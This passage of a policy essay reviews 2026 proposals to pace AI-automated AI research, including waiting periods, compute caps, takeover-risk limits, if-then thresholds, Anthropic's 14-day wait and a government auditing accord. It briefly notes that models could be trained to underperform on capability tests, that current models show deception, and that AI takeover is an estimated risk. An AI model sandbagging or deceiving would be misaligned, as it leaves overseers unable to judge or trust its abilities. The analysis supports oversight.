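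The same reader asked what counts as the end of training. Companies often keep training a model after they release it. If every update restarted the nine months, a model might never become old enough to use, but if no update did, a company could turn an old model into a new one. The project's alternative avoids this question by barring models above a set score on a test of ability, whatever their age. Companies might then train their models to underperform on the test. The project thinks auditors would probably catch this by giving the model extra training on research tasks, to see what it can really do, and by having AI systems search the company's work for signs of deliberate underperformance.

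Exemptions for safety work are harder to handle. Without any, the people meant to spend nine months studying a new model couldn't test it or use it to monitor other systems, and the wait would achieve little. But a laboratory could abuse a broad exemption by relabeling its ordinary research as safety research, and much of the work is both. The project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them.

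It also suggests allowing safety research only on a reserved share of computing power, and requiring the company to publish the results and code from that share, apart from approved exceptions. A company that used this share to make its models more capable would pay the full cost and give its rivals the benefit. This neatly avoids judging anyone's motives. But the project acknowledges that researchers may avoid using the company's real code in experiments they have to publish, and so learn less about the models that matter.

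### Laboratories in other countries

An American law would not bind a Chinese laboratory. The AI Futures Project estimates the American lead at about four to eight months, which is shorter than the nine-month wait. If a Chinese company used its newest model for research immediately, it would therefore have a research assistant one to five months more advanced than any its American competitors could legally use. The Chinese company might even do research with a new American model that its maker was selling to the public but could not yet use for its own research.

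The project replies that much of China's progress comes from copying American models and ideas, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. If Chinese dominance became imminent, the United States could speed up again. American companies also can't yet protect their models against theft by a foreign state, so developing them faster might give China a better model sooner. China might also adopt similar rules out of concern for its own safety.

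These replies make a good case for a temporary rule, but they also limit it. The project estimates that acting alone buys a year or so at most, while an international agreement could buy years or even decades. One danger of such an agreement is that companies would accumulate computing power they weren't allowed to use for research, and could use it all at once if the agreement collapsed.

### Computing limits and risk limits

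Under the computing limits, a company would have to use at least 70 per cent of its computing power to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for published safety research. That leaves 5 per cent for making models more capable. It would also have to promise not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data, because otherwise its customers could do part of its research for it.

Of the options that let research continue, capping the share of computing power used for it helps overworked reviewers most. Suppose that the laboratory with ten reviewers and 2,000 results a week used half of its computing power for research. If a cap cut that share to 5 per cent and results fell in proportion, 200 would arrive each week, and reviewers would have an hour and a half for each instead of nine minutes.

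But a fixed percentage adds most of its extra time early, while models are still fairly weak. The AI Futures Project considers this a serious fault because extra time is most valuable later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems can help more with safety research. It makes the same criticism of its own age limit, although less of the time that limit adds comes early.

The project's preferred remedy is a risk limit. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that each company's work leads to an irreversible AI takeover, and the government would set a maximum. In the project's example, development at full speed carries a 75 per cent risk, and assessors think the regime could cut this to 40 per cent without letting China overtake. Each of three leading companies would be allowed a risk of about 1 per cent a month, which would bring the total to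 40 per cent in about 17 months, since 1 − 0.99^(3×17) ≈ 0.40. For comparison, American regulators require the chance of a catastrophic failure in an airliner to be below one in a billion per flight-hour.

A risk limit gives people as long as they need, because a company that can't show its next step is safe enough isn't allowed to take it. However, nobody has a tested method for estimating such risks to within a percentage point. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. The project acknowledges these problems but still thinks the risk limit would be the best option if officials ran it well.

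It also gives reasons to start slowing down before the extra time would be most valuable. Officials would gain practice and set a precedent, whereas a government that waits for the critical moment may change its mind or fail to notice it. The group's members disagree about whether aggressive limits would already be worthwhile, but they all favour trying moderate ones now.

### Legal authority

The AI Futures Project says that the US government could impose such limits today with little preparation. One reader disputed this. No existing law mentions limits on computing or on models' abilities, he wrote, and the two obvious emergency laws are poorly suited to imposing them. The Supreme Court had recently refused to let the president use one of them, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, to impose peacetime tariffs. Congress wrote the other, the Defense Production Act, to make factories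 produce more. He estimated that passing a new law and writing the rules under it would take four to six years.

If he is right, a process that began in August 2026 would finish between 2030 and 2032. Members of the project expect AI to fully automate software engineering between 2027 and 2030, and they are confident that aggressive limits would be worthwhile by then. Another reader answered that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, as it did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The government can also make a company wait without a new law, by restricting its models. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls. But Nolan describes these restrictions as having few rules and little transparency, which makes them a poor precedent for a wait that should treat all competitors alike.

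The project accepts that some of its options may need action by Congress, and suggests that state governments or the companies could enforce others. In a September letter on the New York State Assembly website (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI laws urged the laboratories to work together until safety research catches up. But competitors who agree to limit what they produce may break antitrust law, and Amodei has said that some useful forms of coordination will need government support for legal reasons.

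*What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* proposes an agreement that companies could make without the government. Each company would leave a minimum gap between its major releases, starting at perhaps two weeks and growing by two weeks after each release, up to 12 or 24 weeks. Anyone can check release dates, and Chinese companies might join because a few weeks matter less to a company that is already months behind. But the agreement would cover only public releases, so a laboratory could comply and still use its newest model throughout the gap to build the next one.

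### If-then thresholds

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, is warier of slowing down. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) find the letter's term "pacing" vague and offer their own definition. Under their definition, the government would first identify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. It would then give any company that crossed a threshold incentives to move computing power and staff to other work, either spreading the benefits of existing AI or making automated research safer.

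The idea of a trigger appeared earlier in *Coordinated Pausing*, which proposes that AI developers pause when tests reveal dangerous abilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent agreed that laboratories should pause in that situation.

The main attraction of an if-then rule is that it imposes no burden if the danger never appears. It also avoids using up time early that people may need later, provided officials notice when a company reaches the threshold. But it sets no period for deliberation. Moving staff to safety work would increase the number of people able to check results, while research below the threshold could continue as fast as before. Fist and colleagues acknowledge that a "paced" form of research might still improve AI much faster than today. The shift of resources would presumably last as long as the research stayed over the threshold, so people who weren't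 ready would keep some protection. However, a company could forgo the incentives and carry on.

For now, Fist and colleagues recommend 23 measures, all of them preparations. They include a data centre that outsiders can fully verify and at least $84 million a year for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would write guidelines on managing rapid improvement. Without such preparations, officials would have trouble telling whether a company had crossed a threshold.

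### Amodei's checkpoints and 14-day wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) proposed that companies take adequate time to make each model safe and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. This amounts to a checkpoint between capability levels with no fixed length, so in principle people could take as long as they needed. But as Amodei describes their role, the evaluators would verify, report and help assess, which would not let them stop a company that moved on too soon.

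Amodei saw little point in a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too simple to teach anyone much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying those models to learning human psychology from bacteria. He wants time now because current models show deception and other faults that researchers can investigate. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

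Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, turned this into five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves AI. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help improve its successors. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait without waiting for a law or for its rivals. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes Amodei's argument that even 14 days prevents the tightest version of the loop, in which a new model immediately starts work on the next, and gives researchers more time to study the new model.

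Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, harshly criticizes the 14 days. His *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) supposes that the decisive stretch of self-improvement takes six more generations of Claude. The table combines those six generations with METR's trend.

| Wait before a new model may help with AI research | Length of task the best permitted model can do alone | Most delay over six generations |
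|---|---|---|
| None | 27 hours | None |
| 14 days | 25 hours | 12 weeks |
| 60 days | 18 hours | 1 year |
| 90 days | 15 hours | 1.5 years |
| Nine months | 5 hours | 4.5 years |

Häggström is right that 12 weeks is very little. Amodei calls the 14 days a small first step and an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow. Two weeks is still fourteen times as long as the window Anthropic gave its testers in February. That window closed only when someone approved the model, whereas the new wait ends on a set date even if no one has finished studying it. Anthropic also decides for itself which work counts as improving future models.

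The company further postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh notes that the company's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors evidently didn't expect the delay to ruin the business.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Amodei's own company is winning the race he wants to slow. A common speed limit could suit the leader, since rivals held to the same pace would struggle to overtake it. Amodei answers that governments should make the rules compulsory, and that Anthropic's voluntary steps show the rules are workable.

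OpenAI's leaders responded on the day Amodei's second essay came out by proposing a limit on how much more intelligent than people AI may become. The limit would rise as confidence in safety methods grew. This could give people more time than any fixed wait, because the limit stays in place until somebody raises it, but whether it does depends on who can raise it.

### Auditors by the end of 2026

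The one scheme that the main American competitors have already signed contains no waiting period. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

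On 3 December, the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on deadlines. By 31 December, each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Stan (2026) adds in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards will follow in January. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline.

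An auditor can discover that staff approved a result without reading it, but none of these deadlines makes a company wait for the auditor's opinion, so research continues even if the auditors aren't ready. The audit requirement could still be useful, because the AI Futures Project's limits and comprehension audits would all need inspectors who know how a laboratory works. Companies that have had auditors on site for a year would also find it harder to argue that nobody could enforce a waiting period.

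Much depends on whether the auditors can keep their access. Another of the AI Futures Project's readers pointed out that METR has employee-level access at Anthropic only because Anthropic allows it, and that a company could restrict such access if an audit threatened to delay training. Under a voluntary accord, AI auditors lack the legal right of entry that prevents a bank from turning examiners away when their findings would cost it money.
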